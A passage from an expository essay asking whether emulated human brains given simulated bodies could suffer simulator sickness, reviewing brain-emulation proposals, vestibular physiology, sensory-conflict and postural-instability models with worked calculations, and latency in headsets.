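# Sensory conflict, latency and simulator sickness in emulated brains with simulated bodies

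## Emulated brains, simulated bodies and the argument about sickness

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular brain that reproduces its components and causal dynamics closely enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human or any other mammal. An emulated person would have no biological eyes, ears or limbs, so everything they sensed would have to come from a simulated or robotic body. Many people become nauseated and disoriented in flight simulators and virtual reality headsets, and some feel detached from reality. The usual explanation is that the motion signals reaching the brain differ from the ones it expects, or arrive too late. A faulty simulated body might do the same to an emulated brain, and the emulated person could not escape it as a headset user can, by taking the headset off. No study seems to be devoted to this possibility, so the case for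 or against it has to draw on vestibular science, experiments with delay, clinical reports and what engineers know about connecting brain models to body models.

### What an emulation consists of

The standard account of the idea comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The procedure they describe is to scan a particular brain in detail and construct from the scan a software model that behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguish this from simulation in the ordinary sense. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and suppose its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and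 receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f up to a relabelling of states. (No model of a brain is likely to meet the strict definition, because brains probably contain chaotic dynamics and two copies would drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.)

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a program that imitates a person's conversation might produce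 the sentence "I feel ill" without containing anything like the circuits that make people ill. A faithful emulation of someone who gets carsick would contain those circuits, because it copies whatever was in the brain.

An emulation needs more than a brain model to run for long. Sandberg and Bostrom divide the complete system into a brain emulator, a body simulation and an environment simulation. The body simulation converts motor signals into muscle contractions, or directly into movements, and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulation maintains a model of the physical surroundings and updates it as the body acts. When an emulated person turns their head, motor neurons in the brain model fire, the body simulation calculates how far and how fast the head rotates, and the environment simulation calculates what is now in front of the eyes. The body simulation then sends the brain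 model the corresponding nerve signals from the eyes, neck muscles and inner ear. Each step involves some approximation and takes time to compute. Alternatively, the emulation can have a robotic body. The body simulation then only has to translate between nerve signals and physical hardware, and the real world replaces the environment simulation.

The boundary between brain and body in an emulation is partly a choice. The spinal cord handles much of the learned control of movement, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulation attached to a generic cord might need months of subjective time to adapt, during which its body would be more or less paralysed. They recommend no extraordinary measures, because the human cord has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so including it would add a negligible amount to the scan.

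They do not think that emulation as such strictly requires a body, but a body matters for keeping the brain working, because sensory or motor deprivation appears to produce intellectual and perceptual deficits in people within a few days. Zanichelli and colleagues add that a body makes the model testable. Researchers can compare the embodied model's behavior with the original animal's, and the discrepancies point to missing detail.

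### Adequate and convincing simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom argue that how detailed a simulated body must be depends on the goal. An adequate body simulation gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act. A convincing one feels the same, or nearly the same, as the original body. They make the same distinction for environments. An adequate environment supplies enough input to activate the emulation and let observers evaluate its state, while a convincing one is hard or impossible for the emulated being to tell from reality.

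In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life would probably be adequate for testing and development, although these covered only sight and sound. They estimated that a convincing environment for all the senses would need several hundred trillion calculations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain model itself would need. Realistic touch may also require updates about a thousand times a second. A convincing world need not be physically exact, because people tolerate a good deal of inaccuracy. For example, they accept a 20% change in an object's length when they are not attending to it and about 3% when they are.

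Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation may need a convincing environment, rather than an adequate one, only where the long-term psychological welfare of an emulated person or other mammal is a concern. They think a person in a merely adequate world would probably find it confining or short of stimulation, though the person might adapt. They are not describing nausea or a sense of unreality. But adequacy is a standard of function, so a body could count as adequate because it let its owner see, walk and answer questions, even if it made them feel ill the whole time. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that early emulations need only adequate bodies and that the body is therefore no major bottleneck. If developers followed that advice, they would build the first emulated people's bodies to a specification that doesn't cover comfort.

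### Emulation by late 2026

By December 2026 the nearest thing to an embodied emulation was a partial model of a fruit fly. Researchers had mapped the neurons and synapses of the whole central nervous system, known as its connectome, in one female and one male fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes the male map as the largest brain map to date. Several groups had run a fly connectome as a network of simplified spiking neurons inside a virtual fly body, although the fly in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) used a map of the brain without the nerve cord. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) tuned nothing before putting their network into its body, and their fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, against 18% for a network with rewired connections.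 Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt that loop and found that its apparent dependence on the wiring came from a hand-written steering rule, to which the network contributed a single number. Muñoz Arias's own models of both flies produced reflexes, leg rhythms and command signals, but coordinated six-legged walking and stable flight each needed an engineered controller. Realistic movement is also weak evidence that a brain model is faithful, since Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, obtained lifelike fly walking from a worm's connectome by using a trained network to translate between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. After a wave of popular demonstrations with the male connectome, Mineault (2026) concluded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "We have not uploaded flies." Mammals are much further off. The Allen Institute's *how far are we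 from a human brain simulation* (2026) cites mouse models of single regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 230,000 of the animal's 70 million neurons, and estimates three to eight years for full fly and zebrafish emulations and a few decades for a human one.

### How a brain keeps track of its own movement

The balance organs of the inner ear are the part of the body that matters most to the sickness argument. Each inner ear contains three semicircular canals, set roughly at right angles to one another, and two otolith organs, the utricle and the saccule. These organs and the brain circuits that use their signals make up the vestibular system.

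The canals sense rotation. Each canal is filled with fluid. When the head turns, the fluid lags behind because of its inertia and pushes on a jelly-like flap, the cupula. This bends the hair cells beneath the cupula, which changes the firing of the vestibular nerve. During ordinary head movements, this firing follows the speed of the turn quite well. If the rotation continues at a constant speed, the fluid catches up, the cupula springs back and the sense of turning fades. When the rotation stops, the fluid keeps moving for a while and the person feels a turn in the opposite direction.

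The otolith organs sense linear acceleration and gravity. Calcium carbonate crystals lie on a soft layer above their hair cells. The crystals are denser than the fluid around them, so they slide slightly when the head tilts or speeds up. A backward tilt and a forward acceleration can shift the crystals identically, so the brain needs the canals, the eyes and other cues to tell them apart. Designers of flight simulators exploit this ambiguity by tipping the cabin back to suggest forward acceleration.

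Sandberg and Bostrom consider the balance signals relatively simple to simulate, since they depend only on fluid movement and pressure in the canals and on gravity's effect on the utricle and saccule. They describe the computing power needed as minuscule compared with that for the other senses.

Proprioception is the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving. It relies on receptors in the muscles and tendons, chiefly the muscle spindles, which respond to stretch. The brain combines their signals with its own commands to the muscles. *Whole-Body Motion, Motion Sickness, and Locomotion Interfaces* (1995), a chapter in the US National Research Council's survey of virtual reality, describes how experimenters can fool the brain by vibrating the biceps of a restrained arm. The vibration excites the spindles, and the person feels the forearm extending although it has not moved. In an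 emulation, the body simulation would generate proprioceptive signals from its own record of the limbs and would not need data from the simulated environment.

A brain also predicts the sensations that its own movements will cause. It bases the prediction on the efference copy, an internal copy of the command it sends to the muscles. Sensations that match the prediction attract little notice. The National Research Council gives the example of running, in which the force on the feet swings between zero and about three times body weight with every stride. Runners hardly register these forces, but the same forces feel very strong when something outside the body applies them.

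Sensory conflict is a difference between the motion signals the brain receives and those it expects. Two senses can disagree without conflict if the brain has learned from long experience to expect the disagreement. Conflict can also occur when all the senses agree with one another, if their signals differ from what the brain expects.

The vestibulo-ocular reflex ties vision tightly to the inner ear. When the head turns to the right, signals from the semicircular canals drive the eyes to the left at nearly the same speed, so the image on the retina stays still. The reflex runs through a chain of about three neurons and starts to move the eyes within roughly a hundredth of a second, much faster than vision alone could. This is why print stays legible when a reader shakes their head at moderate speed but blurs when somebody shakes the page instead. In an emulation, the reflex circuit would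 belong to the brain model and the eyes to the body simulation, so the signal for every corrective eye movement would have to pass from one program to the other.

### Simulator sickness and how researchers score it

The term "simulator sickness" goes back to the flight simulators of the 1950s. Havron and Butler published what is usually counted as the first description in 1957, after evaluating a helicopter trainer for the US Navy and finding that it made many of its users ill. The term now covers nausea, disorientation and eye strain from any simulator, though the same complaint from virtual reality is often called cybersickness. Experienced pilots suffer more in flight simulators than trainees do. The National Research Council's explanation is that pilots have learned to anticipate patterns of force that the simulator does not produce.

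Vomiting is only the extreme end of the condition. According to the National Research Council, milder stimulation tends to cause drowsiness, fatigue and headache, and most low-grade motion sickness probably goes unrecognised. No physiological measure, such as heart rate or stomach activity, had proved reliable enough to replace asking people how they felt.

Most researchers ask users about their symptoms with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire, which Robert Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993 after analysing reports from users of Navy flight simulators. The user rates each of 16 symptoms as absent (0), slight (1), moderate (2) or severe (3). The researcher then adds up the ratings in each of three overlapping groups of seven symptoms and multiplies each sum by a fixed weight.

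| Scale | Symptoms that count towards it | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nausea | general discomfort, increased salivation, sweating, nausea, difficulty concentrating, stomach awareness, burping | 9.54 |
| Oculomotor (eye strain) | general discomfort, fatigue, headache, eye strain, difficulty focusing, difficulty concentrating, blurred vision | 7.58 |
| Disorientation | difficulty focusing, nausea, fullness of head, blurred vision, dizziness with eyes open, dizziness with eyes closed, vertigo | 13.92 |

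The total score is the sum of the three unweighted sums, multiplied by 3.74. For example, a user might report moderate nausea, along with slight general discomfort, slight stomach awareness and slight dizziness with eyes closed. The unweighted sums are then 4 for nausea, 1 for eye strain and 3 for disorientation, which gives scale scores of about 38, 8 and 42 and a total of about 30. The scores are not percentages, and each scale has a different maximum (the total can reach about 236). Five of the symptoms count toward two scales, so scores on different scales tend to rise together.

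None of the questionnaire's 16 items covers derealization, the feeling that the world is unreal, or depersonalization, the feeling of being detached from one's own self or body. A study that relies on this questionnaire alone therefore cannot show whether participants experienced either.

### The argument

The worry about emulations has four premises.

1. Motion signals that conflict with what the brain expects, or that arrive late, cause nausea, disorientation and derealization in people.
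2. An emulation's simulated body would produce such signals.
3. The emulated brain would respond to them as a biological brain does, and the response would be felt.
4. Neither adaptation nor repair would end it.

If all four hold, imperfect embodiment could cause chronic suffering.

The first premise is about living people, and it groups several effects that might differ in cause or frequency. For instance, evidence that late images cause nausea would not by itself show that they cause derealization.

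The second is about engineering. It concerns the signals that reach the brain model, regardless of how the simulated world looks to an observer, and it may be true of some designs but not others. An emulation in a wholly virtual world would face different sources of error from one that operates a robot.

The third premise combines two claims. The first is that the emulated circuits would do what the biological ones do, including producing the changes in breathing, gut and attention that accompany nausea. The second is that the emulation would consciously experience this. Someone who doubts that software can be conscious may accept the first claim and reject the second. On that view, the emulation would show every sign of sickness without anyone suffering.

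The fourth premise is that adaptation and repair both fail, so temporary sickness becomes chronic. In adaptation, the brain learns a new relation between movement and sensation, which reduces the conflict. Repair is anything the operators might do from outside, such as correcting the body simulation, altering the brain model or stopping the run. The premise requires both to fail because either would be enough to prevent chronic sickness.

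The application to emulations is an inference, because all measurements of motion sickness come from people and other animals with biological brains and bodies, and the fly models of 2026 cannot report how they feel. Evidence from human subjects can directly support the first premise and show how well living brains adapt. The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that an emulated brain resembles a living one in the respects that matter, which no experiment has yet been able to test.

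## How conflicting motion signals produce nausea and disorientation

Whether a faulty simulated body could sicken an emulated person depends first on why faulty motion signals sicken living people. Most researchers who model motion sickness mathematically hold some version of sensory conflict theory, but the versions differ on which unexpected signals cause sickness, and so on what a simulated body would have to get right.

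### Received signals and expected signals

The popular version of sensory conflict theory, that people become sick when signals from their eyes and inner ears conflict, fits only some cases. One is reading in the back of a car, where the reader sees a motionless page while the inner ears sense every bend. In a long, steady turn, the signal from the inner ear's semicircular canals fades while the eyes still register rotation, yet hardly anyone feels ill. The National Research Council describes a helmet that made the head 50% heavier, so that ordinary voluntary head movements brought on symptoms even though the wearers' inner ears sensed each movement correctly. The added weight had changed how the head moved for a given effort of the neck muscles.

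The psychologist James Reason also objected that contradiction between the senses alone cannot cause the sickness, because people who stay in a sickening situation usually get better although their senses contradict one another exactly as before. He concluded that the brain compares its present sensations with those that past experience has led it to expect. *A Heuristic Mathematical Model for the Dynamics of Sensory Conflict* (Oman, 1982) quotes his objection at length.

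Reason and Brand set out this view in their 1975 book *Motion Sickness*, and in 1978 Reason developed it into the neural mismatch model. In this model, a "neural store" records which sensations have followed which movement commands. When a person turns their head, the brain retrieves the sensations that usually follow that command, and a comparator subtracts them from the incoming ones. Any remainder is a mismatch signal, which triggers sickness. To account for sickness in passengers, who issue no movement commands, Reason supposed that the store can also learn patterns of sensation on their own, though perhaps more slowly. Severity increases with the size of the mismatch and the number of senses involved, and decreases with how often the person has recently experienced the same combination of sensations.

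Reason's model is purely verbal. It does not specify what a remembered "trace" consists of, or when one begins and ends. It also gives the brain's calculation of a mismatch no function other than causing sickness.

### Oman's observer model

Charles Oman, an engineer at MIT, borrowed the mathematics from automatic control. When engineers have to steer a vehicle whose position and speed they can measure only through noisy instruments, they usually use an "observer", a running model of the vehicle that predicts what the instruments should read. The observer uses the gap between the prediction and the reading to correct its estimate of the vehicle's position and speed. Oman proposed that the brain estimates the body's position and movement in the same way.

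Three equations describe the body and its sense organs:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

u = m + nₑ

a = Sx + nₐ

Here x is the body's actual state, a list of quantities such as joint angles, head speed and the displacement of the cupula in each canal. The matrix A describes how this state changes by itself, for instance under gravity. The list u contains the forces acting on the body, and B describes their effect, which depends on mass and inertia. Some of these forces come from motor commands, m, and the rest from outside disturbances, nₑ, such as a shove or a moving deck. The sensory signals, a, depend on the state through S, which describes the sense organs, and include random noise, nₐ.

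The brain cannot observe x directly, so it keeps an estimate, x̂, and acts on that:

m = C(d − x̂)

The desired state is d, and C converts the difference between desired and estimated state into muscle commands. The brain also has its own approximations of the body and sense organs, Â, B̂ and Ŝ, which together make up its internal model. It uses them to predict its sensory input and to find the error:

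â = Ŝx̂

c = a − â

The predicted input is â, and c is the sensory conflict. (Oman uses "efference copy" for the predicted input â, where most writers mean the copy of the command m.) The last step updates the estimate:

dx̂/dt = Âx̂ + B̂m + Kc

The first two terms are the internal model's prediction from the current estimate and the command. The third corrects that prediction, and K determines how much each sense influences the correction. A noisy sense should have little influence.

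In Oman's model, the conflict signal helps a person keep their balance. If someone bumps into a standing person, the resulting sensations don't match what the brain predicted. The brain adjusts its estimate of the body's motion until it accounts for them, and the new estimate produces a command that restores balance. The conflict then disappears. Noise and bumps never stop entirely, so under this model some conflict is always present in daily life and does no harm.

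Conflict persists when the internal model no longer fits. Reversing goggles change S, a heavy helmet changes B, and weightlessness removes the gravity terms from A. To remove the conflict, the brain must adapt by revising Â, B̂ and Ŝ. A late signal also creates conflict, because the brain compares it with a prediction for the present moment. *Learning to stand with unexpected sensorimotor delays* found that people reported unexpected movement more often as the delay between their balancing efforts and the resulting motion increased.

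To get from conflict to sickness, Oman combines the conflicts in the different senses into one number. If the senses do not interact, this is

h = w₁c₁² + w₂c₂² + …

where each w is the person's sensitivity to conflict in one sense. Squaring removes the sign, since clockwise and anticlockwise errors are equally nauseating. It also makes small everyday conflicts count for little.

The time course comes largely from experiments by Bock and Oman. Participants wearing glasses that reversed left and right turned their heads about twice a second for several minutes at a time. They rated their discomfort relative to a moderate level, which they called 10. Discomfort was slow to appear, but then rose soon after each new bout of movement began and fell only partly during rests with the eyes closed. Most participants needed several hours to recover completely. Oman's *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness*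 (1990) therefore passes h through two averaging processes, one taking about a minute and the other about ten. Nausea begins when their output crosses a threshold. The slow process also sets the sensitivity of the fast one, so a head movement that was harmless at first can later cause nausea almost at once.

The threshold implies that a simulated body could contain small errors indefinitely without making the emulation ill. Since the averaging is slow, a constant moderate error may do more harm than a large one that lasts a few seconds.

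### A worked example: seeing a turn that the inner ear does not report

Consider a person sitting still in a headset. The scene moves as it would if they were turning to the right at 30 degrees per second. Vision therefore reports 30 and the canals report 0. The person issues no command to turn, so B̂m is zero. Suppose the brain expects any turn to continue at its present speed, so that Âx̂ is zero too, and let K be 0.4 per second for vision and 0.2 for the canals. (These values are illustrative.) The estimated speed of turning then obeys

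dx̂/dt = 0.4(30 − x̂) + 0.2(0 − x̂) = 12 − 0.6x̂

If the estimate x̂ starts from zero, it follows x̂ = 20(1 − e^(−0.6t)) and levels off at 20 degrees per second. The person then feels that they are turning at two thirds of the speed of the scene, an illusion called vection.

Now let sensitivity to conflict be 0.2 for vision and 1 for the canals, for reasons that will become clear below.

| Time | Felt speed, x̂ | Visual conflict, 30 − x̂ | Canal conflict, 0 − x̂ | Combined conflict, h |
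| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 0 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
| 1 s | 9 | 21 | −9 | 169 |
| 5 s | 19 | 11 | −19 | 385 |
| much later | 20 | 10 | −20 | 420 |

The signals from the eyes and the semicircular canals differ by 30 degrees per second throughout, but the combined conflict more than doubles. This happens because the brain comes to expect canal signals that it doesn't receive as the illusion of turning strengthens. Oman thinks simulators may cause sickness mainly in this indirect way.

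If the person had instead turned themselves on a swivel chair, both senses would have signaled 30, and there would have been no conflict because the efference copy would have raised the estimate in step with the movement. If somebody else had spun the chair without warning, both senses would again have signaled 30, but each would have differed from the estimate by 30, producing a conflict until the estimate caught up a few seconds later.

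The example leaves out the fading of the canal signal. *The role of vision in sensory integration models* describes a model in which this signal decays during a steady turn with a time constant of 5.7 seconds. An accurate internal model would predict this decay, so the canal conflict from a scene rotating at constant speed should largely disappear within about 20 seconds. A scene that keeps starting, stopping and reversing would renew the conflict each time.

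### When the error concerns the direction of gravity

The National Research Council complained in 1995 that conflict theories cannot identify which conflicts provoke sickness. Oman's equations partly address this by defining conflict precisely, but somebody still has to choose the weights, and with enough free weights the model can fit a great deal after the fact. The physiologist Fred Guedry raised another problem in 1968, which is that some motions make people sick without any obvious disagreement between the senses. Oman gives the example of moving someone slowly up and down in the dark.

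In 1998 Bles, Bos and colleagues proposed that only one kind of error matters for sickness, the difference between the sensed and the expected direction of gravity, or "subjective vertical". The otoliths register only the sum f = g + a, where g is gravity (taken as pointing upward, by the modellers' convention) and a is now the acceleration of the head. Since gravity is constant and most accelerations are brief, the brain can isolate gravity by averaging:

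dv/dt = (f − v)/τ

Here v is the sensed vertical and τ is the averaging time. The internal model produces an expected vertical, v̂, in the same way. The error, Δv = v − v̂, drives sickness and corrects the internal model. When the head turns, the brain uses signals from the semicircular canals to rotate its estimate of gravity, so errors in those signals can also contribute to sickness.

Wada (2021), in *Computational Model of Motion Sickness Describing the Effects of Learning*, uses a version without head rotation in which the correction is K times the accumulated error. For an up-and-down oscillation, the size of Δv relative to the size of the acceleration works out as

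ω / √((K − τω²)² + ω²)

where ω is 2π times the frequency. With Wada's values, τ = 2 seconds and K = 5, this ratio is almost exactly 1 for one cycle every four seconds. It drops to about 0.07 for a cycle every 20 seconds and 0.08 for a cycle every second. Slow motion gives the internal model time to catch up, and averaging smooths out fast motion. In between, neither process works well. This is roughly what happens to people: O'Hanlon and McCauley found in 1974 that vertical motion caused most sickness at about 0.2 cycles per second. Bos and Bles reproduced that peak by adjusting a single parameter, which is better evidence than a fit with many.

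The model converts the error into a percentage of people who would vomit:

85 × (Δv/b)² / (1 + (Δv/b)²), with b = 0.5 m/s²

It then applies a 12-minute lag twice. An error that stayed at 0.5 m/s² would eventually make 42.5% of people vomit.

Anticipation reduces the error. If the brain correctly predicts a fraction k of the acceleration, the error shrinks to 1 − k of its former size. Wada added a learning algorithm that tried to predict the next movement from the previous ten seconds and simulated 15 minutes of being carried nine metres forward and back. When the movements were regular, k settled at about 0.6. When their direction or timing was random, k kept dropping and the model predicted more sickness. Kuiper and colleagues had found the same pattern in people riding a windowless cart. (Wada chose the rule that sets k by trial and error, so the match supports the direction of the effect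 and not its size.)

These models do less well at predicting what people perceive. Some versions predict that a person who has stopped moving will feel tilted forever. Wada and Bos (2025), in *Theoretical considerations on models of vestibular self-motion perception*, showed mathematically that only one of the three versions they compared always returns to the correct upright. They also report that Irmak and colleagues tested three models in 2023 and found no settings for any of them that accurately described both perception and sickness. This result challenges the models' shared assumption that one estimate of motion underlies both.

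The seated person in the headset is also hard to explain with a strict gravity account. They are upright and the scene rotates about a vertical axis, so nothing suggests a change in the direction of gravity. On that account, they should feel well until they tilt their head. Tilting the head during strong vection does cause disorientation and sickness, but healthy people also become ill from watching a rotating scene without being told to tilt. Small unintended head movements might explain this, or other conflicts might also matter.

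### Evidence from ears, drivers and neurons

People without working inner ears rarely become motion sick. William James noticed this in 1882 among deaf people, and Kennedy and colleagues confirmed it in 1968 by taking people with and without vestibular function into a North Atlantic storm. According to *Estimating the sensorimotor components of cybersickness*, a rotating visual scene that sickens healthy people does not sicken patients with damaged balance organs. So the vestibular system plays an essential part even when the motion is purely visual and the head is still. It is less clear that this supports conflict theory in particular, because Oman gave vestibular conflicts a heavy weight in his model (hence the 1 and 0.2 in the example) to account for the finding. The other senses must also have some weight, since Oman reports that people wearing prism goggles eventually became ill while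 writing or building structures out of cans on a desktop, without moving their heads.

Drivers and pilots seem almost immune to motion that sickens their passengers, and Oman notes that a sick passenger who takes over the controls often recovers dramatically. But drivers also watch the road more closely, so control may not be the only reason. In 1991, Rolnick and Lubow tested the effect of control by rotating people in pairs. Both people received the same motion, but only one controlled it, and that person suffered less. Warnings also help. Wada cites an experiment in which passengers had no control but became less sick when sounds announced the direction and timing of each movement. The motion itself can't explain these results, but they are what one would expect if prediction protects people.

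Conflict theory also implies that some neurons in the brain respond more to unexpected motion than to expected motion. In 1990 Oman reported that nobody had identified one that met the theory's requirements. Later recordings from monkeys have come closer. The nerve from the inner ear fires equally for self-generated and imposed head movements. At the next stage, in the brainstem's vestibular nuclei, some neurons respond about 70% less to movements that the monkey makes itself. Zobeiri and Cullen (2024), in *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information*, traced the likely source of this reduction to the cerebellum. They recorded from 63 output cells in one region of the cerebellum in two monkeys. When they unexpectedly held a monkey's head still as it tried to turn, most of the cells still changed their firing, so those cells must have been receiving the motor command. A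 model that combined about 40 such cells reproduced the reduction seen in the vestibular nuclei.

Brooks, Carriot and Cullen (2015), in *Learning to expect the unexpected*, ran an experiment similar to the helmet one, but recorded from neurons further along the same pathway. These neurons normally fired 0.35 extra spikes per second for each degree per second of imposed head movement, and only 0.10 when the monkey moved its own head. The experimenters then applied a resistance that halved the speed of the monkey's movements. The response to self-generated movement immediately rose to 0.28, close to the response to imposed movement. It returned to normal within about 50 movements as the monkey learned to push harder. When the experimenters removed the resistance without warning, the head moved too fast and the response rose to 0.33.

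This is good evidence that the brain compares expected with actual motion, but it does not quite match Oman's equation. If the neurons computed a − â, then when the head moved at half the expected speed, they should have signalled the missing half with the opposite sign. Instead, they responded to the whole movement, as if the brain had stopped subtracting the expected motion once the prediction failed. If that pattern holds, a small but noticeable error in a simulated neck might produce a conflict signal as large as the entire head movement.

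Some parts of the system do not cancel expected motion. In the 1940s and 1950s, experiments on dogs suggested that two parts of the cerebellum, the nodulus and uvula, were necessary for motion sickness, though later attempts to confirm this failed. In *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, Mildren and Cullen (2026) found that these areas do not filter out self-generated motion, contrary to what researchers had generally assumed. The 95 cells they could compare in both conditions were, on average, equally sensitive to self-generated and imposed movement, and cells tested with the head held still did not respond to motor commands. Such cells could supply the signal of actual motion that is compared with expected motion, but they do not detect conflict themselves. All these experiments concern the control of movement, and none shows that activating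 a conflict neuron makes an animal ill.

### Postural instability

Sensory conflict theory has one major rival. In 1991 Gary Riccio and Thomas Stoffregen proposed that people become sick because they have spent too long unable to control their posture, and rejected the idea that the brain compares its sensations with stored expectations. On a ship, the usual ways of staying upright stop working, and sickness follows unless the person learns new ones. Their theory predicts that people should become unsteady before they become sick, and that supporting the body should protect them. Conflict theory does not obviously predict either.

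In 1998, Stoffregen and Smart had people stand in a room whose walls moved very slightly back and forth. Those who later became sick swayed more than the others before any symptoms began. More recently, *Cybersickness*, a University of Waterloo thesis, tracked the movements of 19 young adults on a virtual roller coaster. Those whose bodies travelled further during the ride reported more sickness. That result fits the theory, but it cannot show whether the movement or the sickness came first, because participants moved and became ill during the same rides.

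Oman's model predicts that unsteadiness comes before nausea, because an inaccurate estimate of the body's motion would produce bad balancing commands within a second or so, whereas nausea takes minutes to build up. Observing that order would therefore not distinguish Oman's model from a rival explanation that predicts the same order.

The evidence on physical support is mixed. The National Research Council reports that passive motion is more sickening when people have to hold up their own heads than when something supports them, as Riccio and Stoffregen's postural theory predicts. It also reports that people walking on a treadmill at a constant speed had few symptoms even when the moving scene did not match their steps, while seated people who watched the same scene felt ill within minutes. Sitting requires much less balancing than walking, so this second finding counts against the postural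 theory. It does not fully fit conflict theory either, since a walker who sees the scene going the wrong way should have plenty of conflict. Oman's model would need to explain why the walker's estimate settles with so few symptoms.

Conflict theory fits the evidence better on the whole than postural instability theory does, particularly the evidence from people who lack inner-ear function. They have great trouble balancing but don't get motion sick. Postural sway may still be a useful early sign of sickness, and an observer can measure it without asking how the person feels.

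### Why the response is nausea

None of this explains why a mistake about motion should upset the stomach. In 1977 the psychologist Michel Treisman suggested that the response evolved as a defence against poison. Many toxins disturb the nervous system, and the fine coordination of eyes, balance and limbs is one of the first things to suffer. An animal that vomited whenever this coordination broke down would sometimes get rid of a poison in time. Vehicles and simulators produce the same disturbance without a poison, and the defence goes off by mistake. (Claremont had made a similar suggestion in 1931.)

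In 1983, Money and Cheung found that dogs were less likely to vomit from certain poisons after their balance organs were removed. This suggests that the vestibular system contributes to the response to poison. It gives some support to the hypothesis that motion sickness evolved as a defence against poison, but doesn't establish it. Oman noted that many researchers found this hypothesis unconvincing, and suggested instead that motion sickness is an accidental result of crosstalk between circuits that control movement and circuits that control vomiting. Before animals travelled in vehicles, sustained sensory conflict would have been so rare that there was little selection pressure to remove the fault.

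Treisman's hypothesis competes with Oman's crosstalk, but it is compatible with both sensory conflict and postural instability, since either could trigger the alarm. The choice between Treisman and Oman matters little for an emulation, because a faithful copy would include the connection whatever its origin.

### Changing how much each sense counts

People differ greatly in how easily they become sick, perhaps partly because some are quicker to stop relying on a misleading sense. Researchers call this change sensory reweighting, and in Oman's equations it is a change in K. If the person in the headset reduced the weight on vision from 0.4 to 0.1, their felt speed would level off at 10 degrees per second instead of 20, and the combined conflict would fall from 420 to 180.

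Izadi Sokhtabandani (2026), in *Recalibrating Reality*, a doctoral thesis from Waterloo, tested this idea in three experiments. In one, people judged which way was up before and after virtual reality. After intense exposure, their judgments moved toward the true direction of gravity and away from the axis of their own body, and those who shifted most reported the least sickness. Another experiment, which used a character whose identity depends on which way up it seems to be, found no general shift, but exploratory analysis suggested that people who came to rely more on vision were sicker. These are correlations, and they may not hold everywhere, since reweighting did not predict sickness on the Waterloo roller coaster.

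In the third experiment, Izadi Sokhtabandani tried to change the weights directly by applying random electrical stimulation to the vestibular system. This was meant to make the balance signal less reliable, so that the brain would rely on it less and the conflict would shrink. Instead, cybersickness got worse and more participants dropped out. The observer model can account for this. If the weight on the canals in the worked example falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the felt speed rises to about 27 degrees per second and the combined conflict rises from 420 to about 713, because the person trusts the misleading scene more and expects a stronger canal signal. The stimulation would help only if it also reduced the brain's sensitivity to canal conflict, the weight w.

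This explanation is tentative. The estimates of cue weights in the third experiment were unstable, so it is unclear whether the stimulation changed the weights at all. In 2020, Weech, Wall and Barnett-Cowan, also at Waterloo, had reported that noisy vestibular stimulation reduced cybersickness. Differences in the stimulation or the virtual task might explain the opposite results.

### What the theories predict for a computed body

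On all these theories, having a program compute the signals makes no difference in itself. For Reason and Oman, sickness depends on how the new body compares with the old one. A brain scan would copy the person's internal model, Â, B̂ and Ŝ, which fits the body they had at the time, while the body simulation would supply a new A, B and S. Even a physically flawless simulated body could therefore make the person sick if its head were heavier than the original's or its canals responded differently. A body with the original's peculiarities would be safer than an idealised one. Engineers could read x and a exactly, which nobody can do in a living person, and a wholly virtual world would contain unexpected jolts only if someone added them.

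If the subjective-vertical account is correct, the requirements are much less strict. An error in the position of a finger, or in the speed of a scene turning about an upright person, should cause little nausea. The otolith and canal signals would have to stay consistent with gravity whenever the head tilted or accelerated, but this is probably among the easier requirements to meet, because the direction of gravity in a virtual world is a stored value.

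Riccio and Stoffregen's theory implies that an emulated person who couldn't keep their balance, perhaps because the simulated muscles responded oddly to commands, should become ill even if every sensory signal was accurate. The same person should feel well when lying fully supported in a virtual bed while the room spins around them. Oman's model predicts that they would feel ill in the bed, so an experiment of this kind could help to distinguish between the theories if emulations ever existed.

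Conflict theory does not support leaving out the balance signals as a way to prevent sickness. A newly emulated person would still expect them, so every turn of the head would produce the full canal conflict of the worked example. People without inner-ear function rarely become sick, but they have generally had a long time to learn not to expect the signals. Making the signals noisy instead would have an uncertain effect, since the two experiments with electrical noise in living people gave opposite results.

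## How delay and uneven timing produce errors and symptoms

A simulated body could compute every sensory signal correctly and still deliver it late, which in Oman's observer model is enough to create conflict. Experiments with headsets and simulators show fairly precisely how large an error a given delay causes. They are much less clear about how much delay makes people ill. (They all measure delay in wall-clock time, whereas an emulated brain could only be affected by delay in simulated time.)

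### Latency, jitter and similar faults

Latency is the delay between a movement and the matching change in sensory input. Engineers measure a headset's latency from the movement of the head to the light leaving the display, so it includes the time needed to track the head, draw the picture and light the screen. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) gives 30 to 60 milliseconds (ms) as typical for commercial headsets, with a reported 12 ms for Apple's Vision Pro.

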